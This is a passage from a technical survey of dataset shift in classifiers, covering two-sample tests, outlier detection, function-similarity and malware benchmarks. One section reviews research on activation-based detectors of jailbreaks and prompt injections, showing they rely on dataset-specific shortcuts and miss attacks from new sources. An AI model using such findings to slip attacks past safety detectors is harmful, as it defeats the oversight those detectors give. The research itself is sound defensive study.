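The distance is 0 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 1 if it makes no mistakes, though some researchers double it. It is the same kind of distance as ½*D* in Ben-David and colleagues' bound on the error in a new domain. In the earlier example of a build mark that predicts malice only within one collection, the mark and the true feature disagree on 27.5% of programs in the collection and on 50% elsewhere. The best source classifier with access to only these two features labels a program "elsewhere" whenever they disagree. It is right 61.25% of the time, which gives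 a distance of 0.225, equal to ½*D* in that example.

Apart from sampling error, the distance is a lower limit, because a better source classifier might find differences that this one misses. Lopez-Paz and Oquab also point out that a source classifier helps explain the shift. Its most important features show what differs between the datasets, and its most confident predictions show which examples are least alike. If it relied mainly on the filler between functions, for instance, a developer would know to test the original classifier with different filler.

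### Comparing average similarities

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, needs no second classifier. It uses a kernel, a function *k*(*x*, *y*) that measures how similar two examples are. A common one is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical examples and approaches 0 as they move apart. With *m* examples *x* from A and *n* examples *y* from B, the usual estimate is

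MMD² = 1/(*m*(*m* − 1)) × Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) + 1/(*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ *k*(*yᵢ*, *yⱼ*) − 2/(*mn*) × Σ *k*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*)

where the first two sums leave out the comparison of an example with itself. In words, it is the average similarity within A, plus the average similarity within B, minus twice the average similarity between the two. If the average is 0.6 within each dataset and 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.2. If the datasets have the same distribution, the terms cancel apart from sampling error.

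The result depends on the kernel. If σ is very small, every pair of examples looks unrelated, and if it is very large, every pair looks identical, so MMD² is close to zero either way. A source classifier learns which differences matter, which can make it more sensitive. Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared the tests on papers from a machine-learning conference, using five pairs of subject categories and 138 to 394 test examples. A small neural network detected the difference in every trial. MMD detected it in 88% to 100% of trials, depending on the pair, and a faster version of MMD in 24% to 97%.

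### Measuring the distance to the nearest training example

Both of these tests compare whole datasets. An outlier test checks each new example separately, by measuring how far it lies from its nearest neighbours in the training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues applied one to radar images in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025). They trained neural networks to recognise ten types of target in simulated images with heavy random noise added. Each network converts an image into 256 numbers just before its final decision, and Rainey and colleagues measured distances using these numbers, scaled to unit length.

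They first found the distance from each image in a reference set of noisy simulated images to its nearest neighbour in the same set. They then set the threshold so that 99% of these distances fell below it. A new image counts as an outlier if its nearest reference image is farther away than the threshold. The test should therefore flag about 1% of new images even when nothing has changed. These are the results for four networks:

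| Images | Flagged as outliers |
|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 1.3% to 1.6% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48.3% to 92.0% |
| Real radar images | 15.8% to 32.1% |
| Real radar images from a steeper angle | 81.6% to 95.6% |
| Photographs of small objects, and pure noise | 100% |

The four networks differed only in their random starting values, yet one flagged about half of the noise-free images and another flagged nearly all of them. The percentages therefore depend on both the images and how a particular network represents them.

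### How many examples a source classifier needs

If there is no shift, a source classifier's accuracy on *n* held-out examples, half from each dataset, has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of √(1/(4*n*)). With 40 examples, the standard deviation is 7.9 percentage points. A normal variable exceeds its mean by more than 1.645 standard deviations 5% of the time, so the accuracy must exceed about 63% to reject chance at the 5% level. With 1,000 examples, the standard deviation is 1.6 points and the threshold is about 53%.

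The figure of 63% is slightly too low because accuracy on 40 examples can change only in steps of 2.5 points. Guessing gets at least 25 out of 40 right 7.7% of the time and at least 26 right 4.0% of the time, so the classifier needs to get at least 26 right, or 65%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also give the probability of detecting a real shift. If the source classifier's true accuracy is 50% plus δ, this probability at the 5% level is approximately

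Φ((δ√*n* − 0.82)/√(¼ − δ²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the build mark, δ is 0.1125. With 40 held-out examples, the developer would detect the shift only 41% of the time, although it lowers the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the mark from 95% to 50%. About 120 examples would give an 80% chance, and with 1,000 the test would almost never miss it.

These are only the held-out examples, so a developer with 80 examples who holds out 40 has 40 left for training, and a source classifier trained on 40 examples may be much less accurate than the best possible one. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) calls such tests unsuitable for small datasets for this reason, and adds that they lose more power because accuracy changes in coarse steps. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing* (2016) is more favourable. It shows that for one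 standard linear classifier, the accuracy test needs at most a constant factor more data than the best possible test, but warns that this factor may matter when there are few examples and many features. A source classifier's failure to beat chance on a few dozen files is therefore weak evidence that they resemble the training data.

### Shuffling whole projects

The calculation above assumes independent examples. Suppose someone randomly assigns ten projects to two datasets, five to each, and takes 200 functions from each project. The datasets differ only by chance. But if the developer randomly splits the functions into training and test sets, the source classifier trains on functions from all ten projects. It can learn to recognise each project and which dataset it belongs to, so its accuracy could be close to 100%.

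Instead of using the formula, the developer can run a permutation test by shuffling the dataset labels many times, repeating the training and testing each time, and counting how often the accuracy is at least as high as with the true labels. Shuffling the labels of individual functions would give the wrong answer here, because it would spread every project across both datasets. Recognising a project would then no longer help, accuracy would fall to about 50%, and the accuracy with the true labels would look like conclusive evidence of a shift.

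The developer must instead shuffle the projects, keeping each project's functions together. The source classifier can then recognise projects just as well after every shuffle, so an accuracy near 100% no longer counts as evidence. Holding out whole projects for testing also helps. A source classifier that has only learned to recognise projects will then do no better than chance on average, while one that has found a difference common to all of B's projects will still succeed.

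Shuffling by project also shows how little evidence a few projects provide. There are 126 ways to divide ten projects into two groups of five, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/126, or 0.8%. With four projects in each dataset, it is 1/35, or 2.9%. With three, it is 1/10, so the test can't reach the 5% level however many functions the projects contain.

If A and B are two builds of the same programs, the developer should instead shuffle by swapping the two build labels within some programs, chosen at random.

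### How easily a classifier recognises a build

Studies that identify which compiler produced a binary show how visible such a shift is, because the task is to tell compilers' output apart. For *Identifying Compiler and Optimization Level in Binary Code from Multiple Architectures*, Pizzolotto and Inoue (2021) built 76,630 files for seven types of processor and divided their code into chunks of 2,048 bytes. On x86-64 code, even the weaker of their two neural networks confused GCC and Clang only 587 times in about 1.2 million chunks. The stronger one identified the optimisation level correctly 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the processor, and most of its mistakes were between `-O2` and `-O3`.

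The tests behind these scores probably didn't keep training and test projects separate. Pizzolotto and Inoue say they removed duplicates and divided the chunks into training, validation and test sets, but they don't mention keeping files or projects together. If they divided the chunks at random, nearly every test chunk came from a file that also supplied training chunks. Kim, Genkin and Leach did not separate projects. When they retrained the weaker network on the filtered 64-bit ARM collection described earlier, it still identified the compiler with 98.5% accuracy. Their own linear classifier reached 99.9%.

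*Source-Free Detection and Impact Analysis of Compiler Optimization Problems in Mobile Applications* did split by project. One of its two datasets covers the same five optimisation levels and seven processors as Pizzolotto and Inoue's collection and may well be part of it. Its score of 93.0% on these files is at the lower end of Pizzolotto and Inoue's range but far above the 20% expected from guessing. On its other dataset, libraries from many GitHub projects, it distinguished `-O0` and `-O1` from `-O2` and `-O3` with 90.8% accuracy. The comparison is loose because it combines the predictions for all the chunks in a library, which should make the task easier.

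None of the three studies reports how accurately the compiler can be identified when projects are kept apart, but that score would probably also be high. If each project appears in the collection under both compilers, recognising the project doesn't reveal the compiler. Familiarity can still help, as it did with the phone recordings of Saeb and colleagues. But compilers are easier to identify than optimisation levels, and the scores for levels remain high when projects are kept apart. A source classifier would therefore detect a change of compiler in almost any pair of collections, even where the change does no harm.

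### Eighteen datasets of prompts

In research on malicious prompts, the sources are published datasets instead of projects or compilers. A prompt is the text that a language model responds to. Some malicious prompts ask directly for harmful information. Others are jailbreaks, which use tricks such as role play to get around a model's safety training, or injections, which hide instructions in an email or other text that the model reads during a task. One common detector is a linear classifier whose inputs are the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the prompt.

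Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. For the language model Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier used activations from the last layer at the end of the user's message. Fomin scored it by five-fold cross-validation and then by leave-one-source-out, with each dataset as a source, except that two nearly identical ones counted as one. These are the AUCs for four language models:

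| Language model | Cross-validation | Whole datasets left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

(The rounded AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, but Fomin prints 16.5.)

The Llama classifier reached an AUC of 0.997 on the official test sets that come with six of the datasets, so testing on held-out parts of the same datasets did not reveal the drop. The drop varied greatly between datasets. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training instead of only its test set, accuracy fell by 25.4 points on jayavibhav, a mixture of harmless prompts and attacks, by 20.1 points on mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a password, and by only 1.2 points on safeguard, another mixed dataset.

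The true gaps may be a little larger. Fomin chose which layer of each language model to use partly by accuracy on the left-out datasets, which slightly raises the scores on them. Also, 10.5% of prompts, all harmless, have an exact copy in another dataset, and leaving out one dataset doesn't remove those copies from the others.

The datasets are also easy to tell apart. A linear classifier trained to identify a prompt's dataset from the activations was right 89.1% of the time, whereas always guessing the largest dataset would be right 14% of the time. The classifier's accuracy reached 96.6% when it used the output of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any one prompt.

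Fomin's similarity measurements support the same conclusion. The average similarity between the texts of two prompts was 0.635 when they came from the same dataset and 0.545 when they came from different datasets. If the measure is the usual cosine similarity, which is a valid kernel, these averages correspond to an MMD² of about 0.18 between two typical datasets. The averages for the activations were 0.751 and 0.662, which give almost the same MMD².

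### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out which features are shortcuts, Fomin trained the detector on the sparse features and compared each feature's coefficient with and without each dataset. If *wⱼ* is the coefficient of feature *j* when all datasets are in the training data, and *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its coefficient without dataset *i*, the feature's retention is

*rⱼ* = minᵢ *wⱼ*⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *wⱼ*

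A retention near 1 means that the classifier gives the feature about the same coefficient whichever dataset is missing. A retention near 0 means that the coefficient depended almost entirely on at least one dataset, and a negative retention means that removing a dataset reversed the feature's effect. One feature that is much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones kept only 3% of its coefficient when the jayavibhav dataset was missing.

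Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest coefficients, 14 (28%) were shortcuts by this definition for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma. These shares depend strongly on the cut-off. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut. If two features carry nearly the same information, a small change in the training data can move weight from one to the other, even if both are sound. When Fomin removed all 14 flagged features from the Llama classifier, the AUC on left-out datasets changed by only 0.1 points. Other features seem to have replaced them, and Fomin does not claim that the flagged features cause the gap.

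Fomin also tried seven ways to make the detector depend less on the datasets. These are the changes in the overall score on left-out datasets:

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Penalising activations that reveal the dataset to a second classifier | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, strongly or mildly | −1.0 or −0.5 |
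| Balancing the types of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | 0.0 |
| Removing the 22 flagged features (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None comes close to closing the gap. Removing 16 directions changed accuracy only slightly on average, but by a lot on individual datasets. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on llmail, a set of injections in emails, and fell by 34.4 points on injecagent, whose injections are in the output of software tools. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

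Fomin concludes that information about the dataset overlaps with information about malice, but the design of the collection makes some overlap unavoidable. After the two similar datasets are merged, six of the 17 contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. Any direction that separates malicious from harmless prompts must therefore also separate those six datasets from those five, even if it captures only malice.

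### Datasets with only one class

The single-class datasets may also have exaggerated the gap. In cross-validation, a detector can label a prompt from any of these 11 datasets correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from. Fomin therefore repeated the comparison on the mixed datasets alone. The average gap was 12.5 points (range 3.4 to 22.2) without BIPIA, which is 95% malicious, and 41.1 points with it.

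So the gap doesn't come only from testing on single-class datasets. But the detector was still trained on those datasets, so it could have learned to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Ruling that out would require training on the mixed datasets alone, and six sources would be very few for that.

Some of the drop in accuracy also comes from the threshold. Fomin used 0.5 throughout, but the threshold that gave the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA to 0.73 on jayavibhav. Using 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA, but by less than one point on jayavibhav. Accuracy on jayavibhav still fell from 94.5% to 69.1%. The threshold doesn't explain that drop, and neither does having only one class in the dataset, since half of jayavibhav is malicious and half is harmless.

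### Pooling scores from different models

Leaving out one dataset at a time produces a different detector for each dataset. Fomin pooled the scores from all the detectors and calculated a single AUC. Pooling can lower the AUC even if every detector is sound. *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies* (Parker, Günter and Bedo, 2007) explains this effect for small studies of gene activity. The class proportions in the training and test sets vary in opposite directions, because an example in one set is missing from the other.

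Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, measured what happens when each test set is a single example. Suppose a dataset has 50 positive and 50 negative examples. Leaving out a positive example leaves 49 positives among the 99 training examples, while leaving out a negative one leaves 50. If the features provide little useful information, a model predicts roughly the average of its training labels, so it gives every positive example a slightly lower score than every negative one. On random data, where the AUC should be 0.5, logistic regression had an average AUC of 0.23.

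In Austin and colleagues' simulations, the effect shrank as the held-out sets grew, because a large random set contains nearly the usual mix of classes. A single-class dataset doesn't, so leaving one out changes the mix in the training data. Leaving out mosscap lowers the malicious share of Fomin's training data from 47% to 41%, and leaving out a harmless dataset of similar size raises it to 52%. Fomin's training procedure gave the two classes equal total weight, which should cancel most of this effect. Other differences between the detectors remain, so their scores may still be on different scales.

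Pooling datasets can also raise the cross-validation score. Judging by the sizes of Fomin's datasets, only about 2% of the pairs of malicious and harmless prompts used to compute the AUC come from the same dataset. The AUC of 0.996 therefore measures almost entirely how well the detector ranks prompts from different datasets, which it can often do just by recognising which dataset each prompt comes from.

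The usual remedy is to calculate an AUC for each test set and average them. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that this removes the bias but gives unstable estimates on small datasets, and that it fails when a test set lacks one class. Fomin could calculate separate AUCs only for the six mixed datasets, and they ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on safeguard. For the detector that used sparse features, their average was 0.867, while the pooled AUC over all datasets was 0.838. The two figures cover different datasets and slightly different settings, but they suggest that pooling lowered the score by a few hundredths at most. The gap on left-out datasets is probably real, although its size is uncertain.

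In a follow-up with 13 datasets, *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) ranked each dataset's malicious prompts against one fixed pool of harmless prompts, so even a dataset with only malicious prompts gets its own AUC. Each AUC may still mix scores from different models. They say every score came from a detector that had not trained on the prompt's dataset, so different detectors presumably scored the harmless prompts.

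David and Fomin also tried a new remedy, adding an instruction after each prompt telling the language model to classify it. This raised the average AUC by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, though they don't claim to have closed the gap. An instruction with the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as one with the labels malicious and benign.

### Rewriting the prompts

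Fomin's analysis doesn't show what the detectors rely on, but Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *False Sense of Security*. They used a language model to replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt and leave the rest of the wording intact, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Detectors trained on the original datasets still labelled between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the harmless prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, the detectors correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them.

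The detectors had evidently learned the typical phrasing of malicious prompts. Some of the errors may instead come from memorisation, because the altered prompts are near-copies of the originals, and a detector could have memorised the originals if most of them were in the training data. But the detectors also rejected 40% to 80% of a separate set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

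Wang and colleagues also tested their detectors on prompts from new sources. They trained each detector on one malicious and one harmless dataset, and the detectors scored over 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. On two other malicious datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, the detectors caught between 0% and 43% of the prompts. They might have caught more with a lower threshold, but these results are far worse than Fomin's, and training on fewer sources is a likely reason. For Llama-3.1-8B, a detector trained on a single malicious dataset caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the training dataset, while Fomin's, trained on all the other datasets, caught 91%.

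Part of this improvement came from having one closely related dataset in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of direct harmful requests and have similar activations. The detector found 71% of their prompts on average when Fomin left out one of them at a time from the training data, but 45% when Fomin left out both.

### Shifts that do no harm, and harm without a visible shift

Two-sample tests and outlier tests compare inputs, and a change in the inputs is not the same as a drop in accuracy. Fomin's datasets are nearly all easy to recognise, yet leaving one out cost anything from 1 to 25 points. In the radar study, Rainey and colleagues recorded the accuracy of the same four networks on the same images:

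| Images | All | Not flagged | Flagged as outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise | 94% to 96% | 94% to 96% | 69% to 83% |
| Simulated, without noise | 91% to 99% | 83% to 100% | 92% to 98% |
| Real | 69% to 87% | 76% to 92% | 52% to 78% |
| Real, from a steeper angle | 26% to 81% | 36% to 100% | 25% to 80% |

The test flagged between half and nine-tenths of the noise-free simulated images as outliers, but the networks classified almost all of them correctly. It flagged far fewer of the real images, on which the networks did worse. Anyone using the share of outliers to predict accuracy would have wrongly expected the networks to do better on the real images.

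The noise-free set had an advantage, because Rainey and colleagues had used noisy versions of 806 of its 1,345 images for training. This probably explains little of the high accuracy on that set, because on noisy images the average accuracy of all 50 networks they trained was only two points lower when the underlying images were new.

Rainey and colleagues conclude that outlier detection can't replace measuring accuracy, and their results support this for comparisons between datasets. Within the set of real images, however, all four networks were 10 to 24 points less accurate on the images flagged as outliers. An outlier test may therefore help to identify doubtful cases within a dataset, even if it can't show the classifier's overall accuracy on that dataset.

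A harmful shift can also be hard to detect, as in the build mark example with 40 held-out examples. If only the correct labels change, no test on the inputs can find the shift. For example, a company might start to forbid questions about salaries that it used to allow. Its employees could send the same prompts as before, and a detector trained under the old rule would accept every question that the new rule forbids.

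A test with even a few labels is far more informative than one without any. If the developer in the build mark example obtained correct labels for 40 new programs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time would almost certainly get more than 30 of them right, while one that is right 50% of the time would almost certainly get 30 or fewer.

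## Test sets built from unrelated sources

A few dozen labelled files are enough to show that a classifier has stopped working. Researchers need a larger external test set to compare classifiers or to identify which kinds of material they fail on.

Most of the recent test sets of this kind for compiled code cover *function similarity*. A function-similarity model takes a compiled function and looks for others built from the same source code. Analysts use such models to recognise library code in malware, or to search a router's software for a function with a known flaw.

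### Building the set

Saul, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called REFuSe-Bench for *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* They downloaded 165,706 C and C++ projects from GitHub using Assemblage, the system that supplied the varied Windows files for the test of XDA. They compiled what they could with Microsoft's compiler in 17 configurations, which gave 807,133 binaries. They then made a grouped split by codebase, with about 80% of the functions for training.

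That still left a lot of overlap, because nearly every program contains the same standard library code. One function, `__raise_securityfailure`, occurs in over 783,000 of the 807,133 files. If a function appeared in more than half of the files, Saul and colleagues therefore allowed it on only one side of the split. They then removed functions with identical bytes, which left 97.7 million functions for training and 24.5 million for testing. Half is a generous limit, since a library function found in 40% of the files could still be on both sides. Saul and colleagues invite others to try a lower one.

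The 24.5 million test functions come from the same website and compiler as the training data, so they are not an external test set. Saul and colleagues added four collections that they had gathered separately or that other people had made. These are 3,095 malicious Windows files from 454 malware families, 40 builds of seven well-known libraries, and two older collections of Linux files.

The benchmark is designed to avoid six faults in earlier datasets. Many researchers put functions from the same program in both the training and test sets. Most assumed that different projects share no functions, although developers often copy code from one another and from websites such as Stack Overflow. Many papers didn't say exactly when two functions count as the same. Some researchers turned off inlining, which ordinary builds use, and most tested only on small sets of Linux files.

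The remaining fault is that many tests have the model search a small pool of functions that always includes a right answer. A real user can't make such a pool without already knowing the answer. The seven libraries each supply between 217 and 74,736 functions, and cutting the pool to 100 could raise a model's score by 53%.

### A simple model against elaborate ones

Saul and colleagues also trained a deliberately simple model, REFuSe. It looks for short patterns in a function's raw bytes and condenses the result into a list of numbers that it can compare with those of other functions. They compared REFuSe with a graph neural network, which analyses how control passes between the parts of a function, and with jTrans, which treats instructions like words in a sentence. They also tested BSim, a tool hand-designed by Ghidra's developers.

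The score is the mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the first right answer. Where Saul and colleagues give a range, this table shows the lower end:

| Model | New GitHub projects | Malware | Seven libraries | Older Linux set | BinaryCorp (Linux) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFuSe | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Graph network, as published | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
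| Graph network, retrained | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| jTrans, as published | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.69 |
| jTrans, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| BSim | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

REFuSe came first on four of the five sets, though on the seven libraries it was less than 0.01 ahead of the fine-tuned jTrans. The Linux versions of four of those libraries were in jTrans's original training data, which may have helped it. On BinaryCorp, jTrans searched pools of 10,000 functions that included the right answer, while REFuSe searched all 4.79 million, so REFuSe's lower score there doesn't show that it is the worse model.

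The published models were at a disadvantage on the GitHub projects because REFuSe had trained on similar ones. Saul and colleagues therefore retrained the graph network on REFuSe's training data, but its score hardly changed. Fine-tuning jTrans closed about 60% of its gap to REFuSe. The remaining gap may not be due to jTrans's design, since they could fine-tune it on only about a quarter of the data and could not repeat the first stage of its training because the code for it isn't public.

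They conclude that the elaborate models don't make full use of their features. In *Simplicity Performs, But Should It?*, Bettaieb, D'hooge and colleagues (2025) similarly found that malware detection benchmarks often overvalue complex models. They recommend comparing these models with simple baselines such as 1R, a rule that uses a single feature.

### What the drops in EXHIB measure

*EXHIB* (Fan, Won and colleagues, 2026) tested nine function-similarity methods on five datasets. The standard dataset contains common open-source libraries, built with GCC and Clang for three types of processor, and another contains obfuscated versions of such programs. The firmware dataset consists of example programs from three microcontroller makers, built with 15 versions of ARM's compiler. For the malware dataset, Fan and colleagues compiled the public source code of Linux malware.

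The last dataset, called "semantic", comes from programming contests. Two functions match if they solve the same problem, even though different people wrote them.

Fan and colleagues report that AUC was generally 10% to 20% lower on firmware than on the standard dataset, and 20% to 30% lower on the contest solutions. These drops mostly reflect how hard each dataset is for a model trained on it, rather than a failure to generalise from ordinary software to firmware. Fan and colleagues trained each model separately on the training part of each dataset and tested it on the rest of the same dataset. The only exception they mention is Trex, which they used in its pretrained form.

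These are the AUCs for five of the nine methods:

| Method | Standard, optimisation level varies | Standard, all settings vary | Firmware, optimisation level varies | Malware, optimisation level varies | Contest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCatalog | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| SAFE | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Gemini | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Trex | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
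| HermesSim | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

The size of a drop also depends on the standard test used for comparison. Averaged over all nine methods, scores on the contest solutions are 20 points lower than on the standard test that varies only the compiler version, but only 10 points lower than on the test that varies every setting. On firmware, the average drop is 12 points when the optimisation level varies and 6 when the compiler version varies.

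Part of each drop may come from smaller training sets. The standard dataset has 1.25 million training functions, the firmware dataset 11,302 and the contest dataset 2,322. Training set size can't have affected FCatalog, because it uses a fixed hashing rule and needs no training. Its four-point drop on firmware must come from the code itself.

The contest test may be too easy because Fan and colleagues split that dataset by submission rather than by problem. The models could therefore train on some solutions to a problem and be tested on others. Their scores on entirely new problems could be even lower.

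### When the best model changes

HermesSim had the highest AUC on the standard, firmware and obfuscated datasets. Fan and colleagues say it led on every dataset except the contest solutions, though on malware it only tied for first or came 0.01 behind. On the contest solutions, five of the other eight methods beat it. Anyone who had chosen a model by its score on the standard dataset would have picked one of the weaker ones for this task.

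A shortage of training data is an unlikely explanation, because HermesSim scored at least 0.95 on malware after training on only 3,669 functions. Fan and colleagues examined its worst errors. HermesSim converts a function into a graph of its computations and leaves out details that a compiler might change, which works well for comparing two builds of the same code. In one contest problem, programmers had to determine whether a train stops at a given station on the way from one station to another. Most compared the station numbers, but one simulated the journey stop by stop. The five matching pairs that HermesSim scored lowest all included that program.

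The two solutions perform different computations, so HermesSim's low scores are reasonable if the question is whether the functions share source code. The contest dataset instead tests whether they do the same job. Trex came third on it without any training on contest code. Fan and colleagues think this is because Trex also learns from short recordings of how functions behave when they run.

### Firmware with unknown build settings

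Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, tested on a separately collected dataset. They trained most of their nine models on BinAtlas, which they had compiled themselves with 320 combinations of settings. They then searched BinAres, a collection of 12,291 binaries from 58 firmware images by 13 manufacturers, and nobody outside those companies knows how the files were built.

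The queries were 54 functions with known flaws, from nine widely used libraries. Three security experts spent over 300 hours inspecting more than 10,000 candidates and identified 1,442 functions in the firmware that came from the same source code as a query. They looked at functions with the same name as a query and at each model's top 100 results. A renamed function outside every model's top 100 would therefore not be on the list, which could make recall look too high.

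On BinAtlas, with inlining on and all settings varying, HermesSim had the right function among its top ten results for 89.7% of queries. On BinAres, its top ten results contained 45.4% of the right functions. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that performance collapsed. Each BinAtlas query had one right answer in a pool of 10,000 functions, while the BinAres queries had a median of 23 right answers in a pool of 3.7 million. Ten results can include at most about 43% of 23 right answers, so even a perfect model would have scored far below 100% on BinAres.

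The ranking barely changed. Shi and colleagues ran three models on both datasets: HermesSim; GMN, an older graph model; and DEJINA, a language model they had adapted to decompiled code. DEJINA was slightly ahead of HermesSim on BinAtlas. On BinAres, HermesSim was slightly ahead in the top 10 and top 25 results, and DEJINA was slightly ahead in the top 50. GMN was far behind on both datasets. Differences of one or two points mean little with 54 queries from nine libraries.

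Even BinAres is not completely external, because SQLite, a database library, supplied some of the training functions in BinAtlas and is also one of the nine libraries that the queries come from. This overlap is realistic, since firmware makers use popular libraries, but it means that BinAres differs from the training data more in its builds than in its source code.

### One malware detector on four other collections

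In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) trained malware detectors on two public datasets of Windows files, EMBER and BODMAS, and tested them on files from other collections. They described every file by the same 2,381 measurements, then chose the most useful ones. Among the external test sets, TRITIUM contains malware found in normal circulation in 2022, INFERNO contains attack tools that security testers use, SOREL is a very large general collection, and ERMDS consists largely of obfuscated files.

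They trained 24 pairs of models and print the best for each external set, which favours whichever pair happened to suit that set. The table instead follows the type that did best on the in-distribution test, a pair of LightGBM models (boosted decision trees) with 384 features. The last column gives its AUC after Vieira and colleagues added ERMDS to the training data:

| Test set | AUC | Malware caught at a 1% false-alarm rate | AUC with ERMDS in training |
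|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 99.8% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| TRITIUM | 99.8% | 96.3% | 99.8% |
| INFERNO | 97.7% | 86.5% | 98.4% |
| SOREL | 94.9% | 35.5% | 65.4% |
| ERMDS | 55.0% | 9.4% | – |

The same detector was almost perfect on one external set and close to chance on another. A developer who had tested only on TRITIUM would have concluded that the in-distribution score was accurate. AUC also understated much of the decline on SOREL, where it fell by five points while the share of malware caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by 62 points.

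Age doesn't explain these results. TRITIUM dates from two years after the newest training files, while SOREL comes from roughly the same period as the training data. Vieira and colleagues attribute the drop on ERMDS to obfuscation, which is plausible given what ERMDS contains.

Adding a third source, ERMDS, to the training data made the detector much worse on SOREL, but the in-distribution test did not show the drop. Vieira and colleagues suggest that ERMDS has a different distribution from the other datasets. If its harmless and malicious files differ in ways that don't hold elsewhere, the detector would have learned a new shortcut from it. Adding sources usually helps, but a source with an unusual relation between features and labels can make a classifier generalise worse.

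On ERMDS, the detector had an F1 score of 83.7% but an AUC of 55%, which means it ranked files little better than chance. Vieira and colleagues list 30,229 malicious and 76,662 harmless files in ERMDS, but no classifier could get both scores with those proportions. The two counts are probably swapped. If 72% of the files are malicious, flagging every file gives an F1 score of 83.5%, almost the same as the detector's.

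### Detectors of vulnerable source code

Some of the largest drops in score occur in research on detecting vulnerable source code. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) reports that a detector called LineVul had an F1 score of 91.0% on BigVul, the dataset it was trained on, but 13.1% on ICVul, 1.9% on Devign and zero on Juliet, a set of artificial test programs.

Such low scores mean that LineVul flagged hardly any of the vulnerable functions. Only about 6% of the functions in BigVul are vulnerable, compared with almost half in Devign, where flagging every function would give an F1 score of 65%. As with CodeBERT on the Java methods, a lower threshold might have recovered part of the score. The F1 scores also don't measure how well LineVul ranked the functions.

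In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) built BenchVul, a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions. It covers 25 types of flaw, and people checked each example. A model trained on BigVul scored 0.776 on BigVul but 0.519 on BenchVul, which is close to guessing if the score is accuracy. When the model was trained on CVEfixes instead, its score fell from 0.713 on CVEfixes to 0.607 on BenchVul.

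But the score of a model trained on TitanVul, Li and colleagues' own training set, rose from 0.584 to 0.767. They credit the cleaner labels in TitanVul. Cleaner labels in BenchVul may matter just as much, because even a good model can't score well on a test set with many wrong labels. The two sets are also more alike than a training set and an external test set should be. Li and colleagues drew both from the same seven public datasets and filtered both with language models, though they removed shared examples.

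Adding artificial examples to the training data raised the score to 0.874. The system that generated them had also generated some of BenchVul's examples of rare flaws. No example was in both the training data and BenchVul, but the model could have learned the generator's style, much as the function-start network learned a padding convention that also held in Chromium.

Some studies find much smaller drops. *Data and Context Matter* (2025) reports F1 scores of 91% and 94.7% for two models on BigVul, and 87% and 89.1% on another dataset, PrimeVul. It credits pretrained models and clean, varied, balanced training data. Overlap between the datasets may also explain the small drops. Li and colleagues found that 17.3% of the vulnerabilities in BigVul also occur in PrimeVul, which is about 1,800 functions, or 38% of the much smaller PrimeVul. Unless the models' developers removed these functions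 from one of the datasets, PrimeVul was partly familiar to the models.

### Separating the explanations for a drop

A classifier can score lower on a new collection because it learned shortcuts or memorised sources in the old one. The score can also drop because the new examples are harder, the labelling rules or class proportions differ, or the task has changed.

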